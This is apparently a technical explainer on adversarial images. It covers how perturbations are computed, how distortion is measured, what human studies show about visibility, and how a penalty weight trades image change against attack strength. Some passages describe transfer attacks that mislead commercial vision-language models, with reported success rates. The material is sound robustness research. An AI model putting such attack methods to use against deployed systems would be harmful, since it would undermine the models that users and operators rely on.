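# Distortion and attack strength in adversarial images: what a penalty on visual change does

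## Adversarial images and what is being traded

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture altered by computation so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. The alteration is usually faint and often invisible to people. Researchers make such images to test how reliable a model is. Some also make them for protection, and *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mentions harder CAPTCHAs and shielding faces from recognition software. In both uses, the maker wants the model to be wrong and the picture to still look like the original, but changes that make a wrong answer more likely often alter the picture's appearance more.

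Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) give a typical example in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They took a photograph that Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, correctly labelled a curly-coated retriever, and added a faint computed pattern. The classifier labelled the resulting adversarial image a microwave. The original photograph is the *carrier image*, x. The pattern is the *perturbation*, δ, which is the adversarial image minus the carrier image, pixel by pixel. The *distortion* is the size of the perturbation under a stated measure, which is not the same as its visibility to a person.

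In the retriever's case, the distortion, measured as Euclidean length, was 0.7, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Inception v3 takes in 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. If the perturbation were spread evenly over them, each would change by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Real perturbations are less even, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the change.

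### Finding the perturbation

A classifier computes a score for each possible label from a picture and outputs the label with the highest score. This long calculation depends on millions of numbers, called the model's weights, which training adjusts. Training computes a loss, which is high when the model's output is wrong, and then the gradient of that loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight changed. Adjusting the weights in small steps against the gradient makes the model more accurate.

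An attack uses the same method as training. The attacker holds the weights fixed and optimises the input, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would push the model towards error. The attacker moves the pixels a little in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The standard tools for training networks solve this optimisation problem reasonably well.

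Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simple linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score moves by ε × m × n. Each value changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of values. For the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input and a shift of 1/255, the score moves by about 1,050 × m, as much as moving about a thousand values of average weight across their full range.

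Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to apply. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the training loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. That step made a range of networks fail on most of their test images.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared perturbations computed to cause errors with random noise, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. Computed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 made the network misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits.

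### What the attacker knows and wants

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Rony and colleagues had this access to Inception v3. Companies that sell access to a model rarely publish its weights, but an attacker without them can use a *transfer attack*, which computes the image on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this strictly, so that the attacker sees neither the target's weights nor its gradients and sends it no queries while making the image. Query-based attacks fall between white-box and transfer attacks because the attacker submits trial images to the target and adapts to its outputs.

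Attacks also differ in their goal. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one, such as "microwave". Targeted attacks need a bigger change to the image, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how much bigger in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attacks on a digit classifier succeeded every time, but the average distortion was 1.94 when they could count the easiest wrong digit for each image, 3.47 for a wrong digit picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest one. The success rate alone would not have shown this threefold difference in distortion.

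To steer the optimisation, the attacker needs a number that registers partial progress. This is the *attack loss*, computed from the model's output, which falls as the model comes closer to the output the attacker wants. Many attack losses build on the *margin*, the score of the correct answer minus the best rival score:

margin(x) = Z_y(x) − max Z_i(x), over all labels i other than y

Z is the model's scores and y is the correct label. Suppose the correct label, "retriever", scores 9 and the runner-up scores 6. The margin is 3, and an untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. A targeted attack reduces the corresponding gap, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score.

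Vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in sentences, do not score a fixed list of labels. Shahgir and co-authors describe the usual workaround. The attacker picks a second picture showing the content that the model should detect in the adversarial image. The attacker also uses several surrogate vision encoders, which are networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The attack loss falls as the encoders' output for the adversarial image becomes more similar to their output for the second picture.

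The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of tested images on which the attack produces the intended result. Researchers can measure it for a classifier by comparing labels. When the model outputs sentences, someone must judge whether the attack succeeded, and researchers now commonly use another language model to do this. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a targeted attack succeeds if the judging model finds the description of the adversarial image consistent with the target picture, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the description differs in meaning from that of the original image. Shahgir and colleagues have their judge grade the similarity of two captions from 0 to 1, and count 0.5 or more as success.

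### What makes an attack strong

"Attack strength" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

The simplest measure of attack strength is the success rate on the model for which the attacker computed the image. Another is the model's confidence in its wrong answer, and the two measures can give opposite rankings. Goodfellow and colleagues ran their one-step attack with the same ε on two digit classifiers. The simpler one misread 99.9% of the images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deeper one, called a maxout network, misread only 89.4%, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the attacker choose the confidence in advance through a parameter κ, which sets how far the target label must outscore every other label before the attack loss stops falling.

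The third meaning is success on models the attacker never had access to, which is usually the hardest kind to achieve. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to resist attack. It classified 64% of images correctly under transfer attacks, compared with 46% under white-box attacks. Attack success rates vary widely among current commercial models. Shahgir and colleagues tested the strongest version of PRAFAttack, a recent transfer attack, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off or kept low. It succeeded 31.9% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, 45.5% on Gemini 4 Argon and 69.1% on Claude Opus 5.5.

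There are signs in the earliest data that adversarial images need more distortion to fool models other than the one they were made on. Szegedy and colleagues made one set of images on a lightly regularised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.062, and these fooled five other models between 2% and 23% of the time. A second set, made on a heavily regularised classifier, had an average distortion of 0.14 and fooled the other models between 34% and 76% of the time. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the surrogate model changed along with the distortion. Still, it is a reason to be careful with an attack that stops at the first successful perturbation. The resulting image has only just crossed one model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie elsewhere.

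### Three ways to pose the problem

The attacker wants both a low attack loss and a low distortion, but reducing one tends to increase the other. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write this as one problem with two objectives and note that the trade-off is inherent. Getting a single answer requires deciding how to combine the objectives. In the table, L is the attack loss and D(δ) is the distortion. Every value of the altered picture, x + δ, must also stay between 0 and 1 so that it remains a valid image.

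| Problem | Formula | Fixed in advance | Left to the optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that succeeds | minimise D(δ) subject to the model giving the wanted answer on x + δ | the answer | the distortion |
| Strongest attack within a budget | minimise L(x + δ) subject to D(δ) ≤ ε | the budget ε | the attack loss |
| Weighted sum | minimise L(x + δ) + λ · D(δ) | the penalty weight λ | both |

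The first line defines a *minimum-norm attack*. Researchers usually report its result as an average or median distortion. The second sets a *budget*, a hard limit that most often applies to the largest change in any pixel value and appears as a fraction such as 8/255. There the natural report is the success rate at that budget, which Cinà and colleagues define as

ASR(ε) = (number of images with a successful perturbation of size at most ε) / (number of images tested)

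The two reports are connected, since the median distortion of a minimum-norm attack is the budget at which half the images succumb.

The weighted sum was the first of the three methods used in practice, and it began as a workaround. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label, but they called computing it exactly "a hard problem". A model's label stays the same as pixels change and then switches abruptly, so the optimiser has no slope to follow before the switch. Rony and colleagues add that an image that exceeds a distortion budget can be moved back to the nearest image within the limit, but no such simple correction will restore a required label. Szegedy's group therefore dropped the label requirement and added the distortion to the attack loss as a *penalty term*. They minimised the sum with a standard algorithm, L-BFGS, and searched for a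 weight at which the label still changed.

The method worked on every network they tried. They published altered versions of randomly chosen photographs, all of which AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or between one and two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They acknowledged that the method was approximate, because the weighted sum would recover the smallest change exactly only if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), and a neural network's loss is not.

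Papers use different letters for the weight and attach it to different terms, which causes a good deal of confusion. Here λ always multiplies the distortion, as in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), so a larger λ means less distortion. Carlini and Wagner instead put a constant c on the attack loss and minimise D(δ) + c · L(x + δ). Dividing by c doesn't change the best δ, so c = 1/λ, and their c = 10 is λ = 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues also wrote c, but they put it on the distortion, so their c is the same as λ. They describe a search for the smallest c that succeeds, but with c in that position, the largest c that succeeds gives the closest image. Rony and colleagues reproduce both formulas within a page of each other, with a capital C on the distortion in one and on the attack loss in the other.

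### The price of a less visible change

A budget caps distortion, while λ sets how much the attack loss must fall to justify more of it. At λ = 0.1, one more unit of distortion is worthwhile only if it lowers the attack loss by more than 0.1. Two recent measurements suggest that the relationship between λ and how much strength an attacker gives up for a fainter perturbation is less simple than this rule implies.

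Shahgir and colleagues report that PRAFAttack with three surrogate encoders succeeds 61.6% of the time when each pixel value may change by up to 16/255, averaged over six open vision-language models. At 8/255 it succeeds 22.5% of the time, so halving the permitted change removed nearly two thirds of the successes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports a much smaller loss for an attack that limits the total change over the whole picture and so can alter a few pixels heavily. Capping the change to any one pixel at 4/255 lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 89.43% to 85.51%. The cap also lowered the median of LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look, by about 68%.

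The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. One is a targeted transfer attack on models that write sentences, and the other is an attack on a classifier that picks labels. Both imposed hard limits on the change instead of using a penalty term, and making the change smaller weakened the attack greatly in one experiment and only slightly in the other. The open questions are how much attack strength is lost when the change is less visible, and whether the penalty term determines that loss or only selects a point on a trade-off curve already fixed by the model, the task and the measure of distortion.

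## Measuring how far an image has changed

A trade-off curve requires a number for distortion, and that number depends on the measure used. Two images with the same distortion budget can look very different, and one image can score well on one measure and badly on another. The oldest measures use only the perturbation's pixel values, while later ones are designed to approximate what a person would notice.

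### Pixel measures and their units

The perturbation δ has n values, one for each colour value in the image. The table gives the usual formulas, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last two columns apply them to a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for classifiers. Such an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and in this example they all change by the same amount.

| Measure | Formula | All values change by 8/255 | All values change by 16/255 |
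|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| L1 | Σ \|δᵢ\| | 4,722 | 9,445 |
| L2 | √(Σ δᵢ²) | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| L∞ | max \|δᵢ\| | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | (Σ δᵢ²) / n | 0.00098 | 0.0039 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE) | 30.1 dB | 24.0 dB |

L1, L2 and L∞ are p-norms, given by the formula (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). A larger p gives more weight to the biggest changes, and L∞ counts only the biggest one. L2 is the Euclidean length from the retriever example. When every value changes by ε, L2 equals ε√n, which here is 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2. PSNR expresses the mean squared error in decibels, on a logarithmic scale, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Doubling every change lowers PSNR by 6 dB.

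L2 grows with the size of the picture, so L2 values for pictures of different sizes are not comparable. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 of only 1.7, while the PSNR is 30.1 dB, as it would be at any size. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies L2 by 255 and the mean squared error by 65,025 but leaves PSNR unchanged. The retriever image that Inception v3 labelled a microwave has a PSNR of about 57 dB, so it is far closer to its carrier image than either example in the table.

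### What an equal L∞ can hide

An L∞ budget of ε only loosely limits L2. If the largest change to any value is ε, L2 can range from ε, when only one value changes, to ε√n, when all n values change by ε. For the 224 × 224 image at 8/255, that range is 0.03 to 12.2.

Real attacks differ less than this, but the gap is still large. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, ran several attacks with the same budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, where the mean squared error cannot exceed 8², or 64. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) came close, at 59.2, because it moves nearly every value by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the changes back within the budget whenever they exceed it, reached only 35.1, because its steps can reverse direction and leave many values changed by less than the full budget. FGSM's L2 was therefore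 about 30% higher at the same L∞. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises L2 and has no cap on single values, had a mean squared error of 3.7, even though its largest single change was slightly bigger than FGSM's.

A reader cannot safely convert a published average mean squared error into an average PSNR, or the reverse. For DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, Liu and colleagues report an average mean squared error of 24.55 and an average PSNR of 40.98 dB. Converting the average error gives a PSNR of 34.2 dB, almost 7 dB lower than the reported average. The two reported figures can both be right, because a few heavily altered images raise the average error a lot but have much less effect on the average PSNR, which is logarithmic.

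### SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS

The pixel measures ignore where a change falls and what surrounds it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of both. It compares two pictures through a small sliding window, typically a few pixels across. In each window, let μ and μ′ be the average brightness of the carrier image and the adversarial image, σ and σ′ their standard deviations, and s their covariance, which is high when both pictures get lighter and darker in the same places. SSIM is the product of three terms:

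luminance = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure = (s + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by numbers near zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and it is 1 for identical pictures.

The same noise lowers SSIM more on a plain background than on a textured one. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 8 levels out of 255 and is uncorrelated with the picture. With the usual constants, SSIM is about 0.99 in a strongly textured patch with a pixel standard deviation of 50, and about 0.51 in a nearly flat patch of sky with a pixel standard deviation of 2. The PSNR is the same in both patches.

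Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the pictures inside a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out the calculation:

1. Pass each picture through a trained classifier, such as AlexNet, and record the outputs of its layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at every position.
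2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by √(width × height) of its grid, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector, φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Identical pictures score 0. The original LPIPS also applies weights to the channels, learned from people's judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left those weights out. Two papers that both report "LPIPS" may therefore have used different networks or weights, so their values may not be on the same scale.

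Deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS) also starts from a network's layers, but it summarises each channel over the whole picture. It uses fractions like those in SSIM to compare images by each channel's averages, which reflect texture, and covariance, which reflects structure. The distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of the results. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) explain in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that these global summaries, along with a smoother way of shrinking the layers, make DISTS tolerant of small shifts. For example, two patches of grass can count as similar even if none of their blades line up.

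Ghildyal and Liu compared these measures with human choices in a dataset where people saw a reference picture and picked the closer of two distorted versions. On the 12,227 comparisons where everyone agreed, L2 matched the human choice 79.7% of the time, SSIM 80.8%, DISTS 91.3% and LPIPS with AlexNet 92.4%. The distortions were mostly blur, compression and the side effects of image-processing software, which are an easier test than adversarial perturbations. When the researchers used PGD to change the closer picture by at most about 4 levels out of 255, they could reverse 21% of the rankings that DISTS had originally got right, 24% for L2, 54% for SSIM and 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet. They judged the changes imperceptible. A high LPIPS distance can therefore come from a change that people do not see, even though LPIPS was the most accurate measure on ordinary distortions.

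Two other kinds of score appear beside these measures but answer different questions. A *no-reference* score estimates the quality of a single picture without using the original, so a sharp photograph of the wrong dog can score well. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections. It summarises each collection by the mean and covariance of its features in an Inception network, and measures the gap between the two summaries:

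FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Changing which adversarial image is paired with which carrier image would leave FID unchanged, so FID cannot measure whether any one image stayed close to its original.

### One dataset at three budgets

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a public set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. They attacked 24,000 images, real and generated, at each of three L∞ budgets and compared the results with the originals. The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

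| Budget | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

The measures do not rise in proportion to the budget. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplies the average LPIPS by about 2.7, but doubling it again multiplies LPIPS by only 1.7. The measures also vary widely between images. At 16/255, an image one standard deviation below the average has an LPIPS of 0.11, close to the average at 8/255.

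Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS is evidence of low measured distortion but does not establish that a person would miss the change. They say the two larger budgets introduce "clearly measurable structural changes".

Two attacks can also have similar SSIM but different LPIPS. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack with the same budget and equal effect on the detector. SSIM was about 0.96 for both, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. The paper also reports that JPEG compression had lower LPIPS than the attack, despite adding significant artefacts. RAID's average LPIPS at 16/255 was also about 0.24, but its SSIM was only 0.63, so an LPIPS of 0.24 does not have a fixed visual meaning across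 papers.

### What people notice

Only human viewers can settle whether a change is visible, and three older studies tested the measures against them directly.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until the picture just began to look different from the original. The researchers tested ten kinds of perturbation on each photograph, including FGSM, PGD, solid blocks and scattered dots. They kept data from the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

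If a norm matched human perception, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same norm. One comparison on the cat photograph counted against every p-norm. Two perturbations each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, so at any given strength their p-norms were equal for every p. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels out of 255 when the changed values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

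The gaps between visibility thresholds could be much larger. On the macaw image, people noticed a PGD perturbation at a median L2 of about 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, but noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at about 4,402. In PSNR, those thresholds are about 42 dB and 29.5 dB, so at 35 dB the PGD perturbation would be visible and the shift towards mid-grey would not.

SSIM failed the same test, and so did distances between the features in Inception v3's last hidden layer. On the macaw, the median feature distance when viewers noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had computed the PGD perturbation to mislead Inception v3. Of the measures they tried, the 3-norm fit best, though it still varied considerably. They did not test LPIPS.

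Laidlaw and colleagues got a much more favourable result with online workers. They showed the workers a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second picture for one second, then asked whether the two pictures were the same. The pairs covered seven kinds of attack, including pixel changes, small spatial distortions and recolouring, each at three strengths. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, which suggests they were paying attention.

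The share of "different" answers correlated strongly with LPIPS based on AlexNet (r = 0.94), and even LPIPS based on an untrained network did better than plain L2 distance. Each point in that correlation is the average for one attack, so differences between individual images largely cancel out. The result is good evidence that LPIPS can compare these types of attack, but weaker evidence that it can predict whether viewers will notice a change in a particular image.

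Liu and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, with 20 attacks, 24 measures and 30,369 annotations from computer science students. Half the attacks were *backdoors*, which tamper with a model or its training data so that a chosen pattern triggers an error. Many of those patterns are conspicuous patches. One group of students compared each altered picture with its original. A second group saw three untouched examples from the same dataset, and a third saw no reference at all. On average, the first group detected 75.9% of the altered pictures, the second 62.2% and the third 67.9%. The third group detected more than the second but also raised more false alarms. It flagged 23.7% of untouched pictures, compared with 12.5% in the second group and 5.2% in the first.

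The table shows how well five measures matched the order in which people detected the attacks. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 or −1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match. PSNR and SSIM have negative signs because higher values mean the images are more alike.

| Measure | Original shown, all attacks | Examples shown, all attacks | No reference, all attacks | Examples shown, noise attacks only |
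|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Among attacks that spread noise over the picture, L∞ was almost useless for predicting detection, because most of them used nearly the same L∞ budget even though some were more visible than others.

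Sen and colleagues rejected SSIM, while Liu and colleagues found that it ranked attacks fairly well when people could see the original. These findings can both be true, because a measure can put attacks in roughly the right order without having a fixed value at which changes become visible. However, SSIM did no better than PSNR in the side-by-side test, so its extra complexity added little there.

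The disagreement over learned measures is harder to resolve. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues found LPIPS clearly better than L2. In *Hide and Seek*, L2 and PSNR did slightly better when the original was visible, and LPIPS did better when it was not. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the difference, because Laidlaw and colleagues included spatial distortions and recolouring, which can change pixel values a lot without making the image look very different. The poor result for network features in the 2019 study may not fully apply to LPIPS, since it concerned one late layer of the network under attack, while LPIPS combines several layers and usually comes from a separate network.

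### Newer human studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether people notice particular attacks, and they give no single budget below which changes go unnoticed. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected larger ones "at a semi-consistent rate". Their experiments used budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Liu and colleagues had already concluded that a budget of 8/255 over the whole picture was too strong to go unnoticed, although most of their pictures were enlarged from tiny originals. They found noise harder to spot in larger photographs with complex content.

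*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people missed most altered pictures even at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Viewers judged 50 pictures, half altered by M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack on vision-language models. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They were also less accurate on untouched pictures at 8/255, so some of the correct flags at that budget may have been guesses.

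A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. These percentages rank the attacks by visibility and show how much it can vary at the same budget. They are not ordinary detection rates, because participants had to choose exactly half the pictures and all 40 were adversarial, although participants were told that only half were.

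How a change is placed can matter even more when it is confined to a patch. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared adversarial pictures with clean ones. The paper's own method chooses the patch's position and colours to limit its visibility. Participants identified these patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches from MPGD, the comparison method. The sample and the range of methods were small, but a gap of 90 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

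### When the measure and the design disagree

Some attacks aim for changes that score high on existing measures but that people may not notice. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to protect photographs of people from software that turns a still picture into a video. The method converts the photograph to L\*a\*b\*, a colour system that separates lightness (L\*) from two colour scales, green to red (a\*) and blue to yellow (b\*). It changes only the colour scales, converts the picture back, and then alters its low-frequency components, which carry broad shapes and gradual shading. A final step limits the change in each red, green or blue value to 16/255.

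Anti-I2V had the lowest SSIM of six protective methods or variants tested at the same budget, scoring 0.80 while the others ranged from 0.82 to 0.86. Its PSNR of 32.2 dB was the second lowest. It did better on LPIPS, where its distance of 0.200 was the third lowest. Its changes therefore rank as the most visible of the six by SSIM but not by LPIPS.

Vu and colleagues argue that SSIM and PSNR are misleading here because both scores rise with pixel-by-pixel agreement in red, green and blue, while people are less sensitive to subtle shifts in colour at constant lightness. The argument is reasonable for the first stage of their method, but the low-frequency stage can also change lightness. They base the argument on the properties of the colour system rather than on viewers' ratings of their pictures.

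Changing colour instead of lightness is not enough to make an attack invisible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people screened for colour blindness. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if its pictures' average rating for visible modification stayed within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. None of the six attacks they tested, three of which change colours, met that standard. Those attacks had no limit on pixel changes, so the result does not show that people would notice Anti-I2V's smaller changes.

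## How a penalty on visual change works

Whichever measure of distortion the attacker puts in the penalty term, it works in much the same way. The attack loss pushes the image away from the carrier image, the penalty pulls it back, and the optimiser settles where the two balance. The balance is easiest to follow with the squared L2 norm, which Carlini and Wagner used in their L2 attack. The attacker then minimises

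λ‖δ‖² + L(x + δ)

### Two pulls on every pixel

Gradient descent moves each pixel value against the gradient of this sum. For a single value, xᵢ, the gradient has two parts:

2λδᵢ + ∂L/∂xᵢ

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the same pair of terms, but with the weight on the attack loss. The term ∂L/∂xᵢ is the attack gradient. The term 2λδᵢ comes from the penalty and grows with the distance the value has already moved, like the pull of a stretched spring. At the carrier image δ is zero, so the penalty has no pull and the attack gradient alone determines the first step. The value stops moving when the two terms cancel:

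δᵢ = −(∂L/∂xᵢ) / 2λ

A value with ten times the effect on the attack loss therefore changes ten times as much. At λ = 10, a value with an attack gradient of 0.02 changes by 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Halving λ doubles the change if the attack gradient stays the same.

With step size η, one step of gradient descent is

δ ← (1 − 2ηλ)δ − η∇L

Each step shrinks the existing perturbation by a fixed fraction, then adds a small change to strengthen the attack. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls this shrinking "perturbation decay". Its attack penalises the unsquared norm of the perturbation, so each step shortens it by a fixed length instead of a fixed fraction.

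### A linear example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the margin at the carrier image is 3 and its gradient has length 4 everywhere. In the most effective direction, each unit of L2 distance then lowers the margin by 4. Any other direction would need more distortion for the same effect, so only the length of the perturbation, t, is left to choose:

margin = 3 − 4t

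The margin reaches zero at t = 3/4 = 0.75, where the two labels tie, so the attack needs slightly more than that. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) gives the general rule that a linear model's minimum distance is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. Real networks have no such formula. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains that attackers instead use step-by-step solvers, which find an upper bound on the true minimum.

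For the attack loss, take the margin itself while it is positive and zero once the attack has succeeded. This is a *hinge* loss, named after the bend in its graph. The attacker minimises

λt² + max(0, 3 − 4t)

Before the decision boundary, the attack pushes outwards with a constant strength of 4 and the penalty pulls back with a strength of 2λt, so they balance at t = 2/λ.

At λ = 10, the balance is at t = 0.2, where the margin is still 2.2, so the attack fails. Running the optimiser for longer does not help. With a step size of 0.01, each step removes a fifth of the perturbation and adds 0.04. The length goes from 0.04 to 0.072, 0.098 and 0.118, and approaches 0.2 without passing it.

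At λ = 8/3 (about 2.67), the balance reaches 0.75 and the attack gets to the boundary. Lowering λ further does not change the exact solution, because the hinge loss is flat beyond the boundary and only the penalty acts there, pulling the image back.

However, an optimiser taking finite steps cannot settle at the boundary. At λ = 1, the penalty pulls the image back with strength 1.5 on both sides, while the attack pushes it forward with strength 4 just before the boundary and 0 just past it. The image therefore keeps crossing back and forth. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues describe this oscillation in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attack keeps the least distorted successful image it finds and fails if it finds none.

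The flat part of the hinge limits how large the perturbation gets. Chan also solves the problem without it, and the perturbation then keeps growing as λ falls, even after the model has changed its answer. In this example the length would be 2/λ at every λ, so λ = 0.1 would give a length of 20 and a margin of −77.

### Asking for extra confidence

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that a slight further change to an image exactly on the boundary may restore the correct answer. Saving the picture can do this by rounding the optimiser's continuous values to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner found that this rounding slightly weakened their images, and they corrected for it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

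Their parameter κ, the lead required of the wrong label, provides a safety margin by moving the flat part of the hinge:

L = max(0, margin + κ)

With κ = 1 in the linear example, the perturbation grows until the margin is −1, at a length of 4/4 = 1.0. This is a third more distortion than the minimum needed for the attack to succeed, and it requires lowering λ to 2 or less. When λ is between 2 and 2.67, the attack still succeeds but gains only part of the extra margin.

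The extra distortion can help an image fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two classifiers on separate halves of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested adversarial images made for one on the other. The success rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model was trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to resist attacks, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. They plotted these results against κ rather than distortion, so the experiment does not show how much more visible the changes became.

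A value of κ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's scores. In the same paper, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one, so a lead of 20 is very large for the ordinary network but small for the distilled one.

The weight λ has the same problem. With a hinge loss and a squared penalty, the attack on a linear model first reaches the boundary at

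λ = (gradient length)² / (2 × margin)

Multiplying every score by 100 would not change any of the model's answers, and the boundary would still be 0.75 away. But the margin would become 300, the gradient length would become 400, and the threshold for λ would rise from 2.67 to 267.

### A loss that never reaches zero

Many attack losses have no flat part. A common one is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^margin), which keeps falling after the attack succeeds, but more and more slowly. In the linear example, its outward push is 3.8 at the carrier image, 2 at the boundary and about 0.2 where the margin is −3.

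At λ = 2.67, where the hinge loss just succeeds, the logistic loss produces a perturbation of length 0.53. A margin of 0.88 remains, so the attack fails. It first reaches the boundary when λ falls to 1.33. Lowering λ further lengthens the perturbation, to 0.83 at λ = 1 and 1.40 at λ = 0.1.

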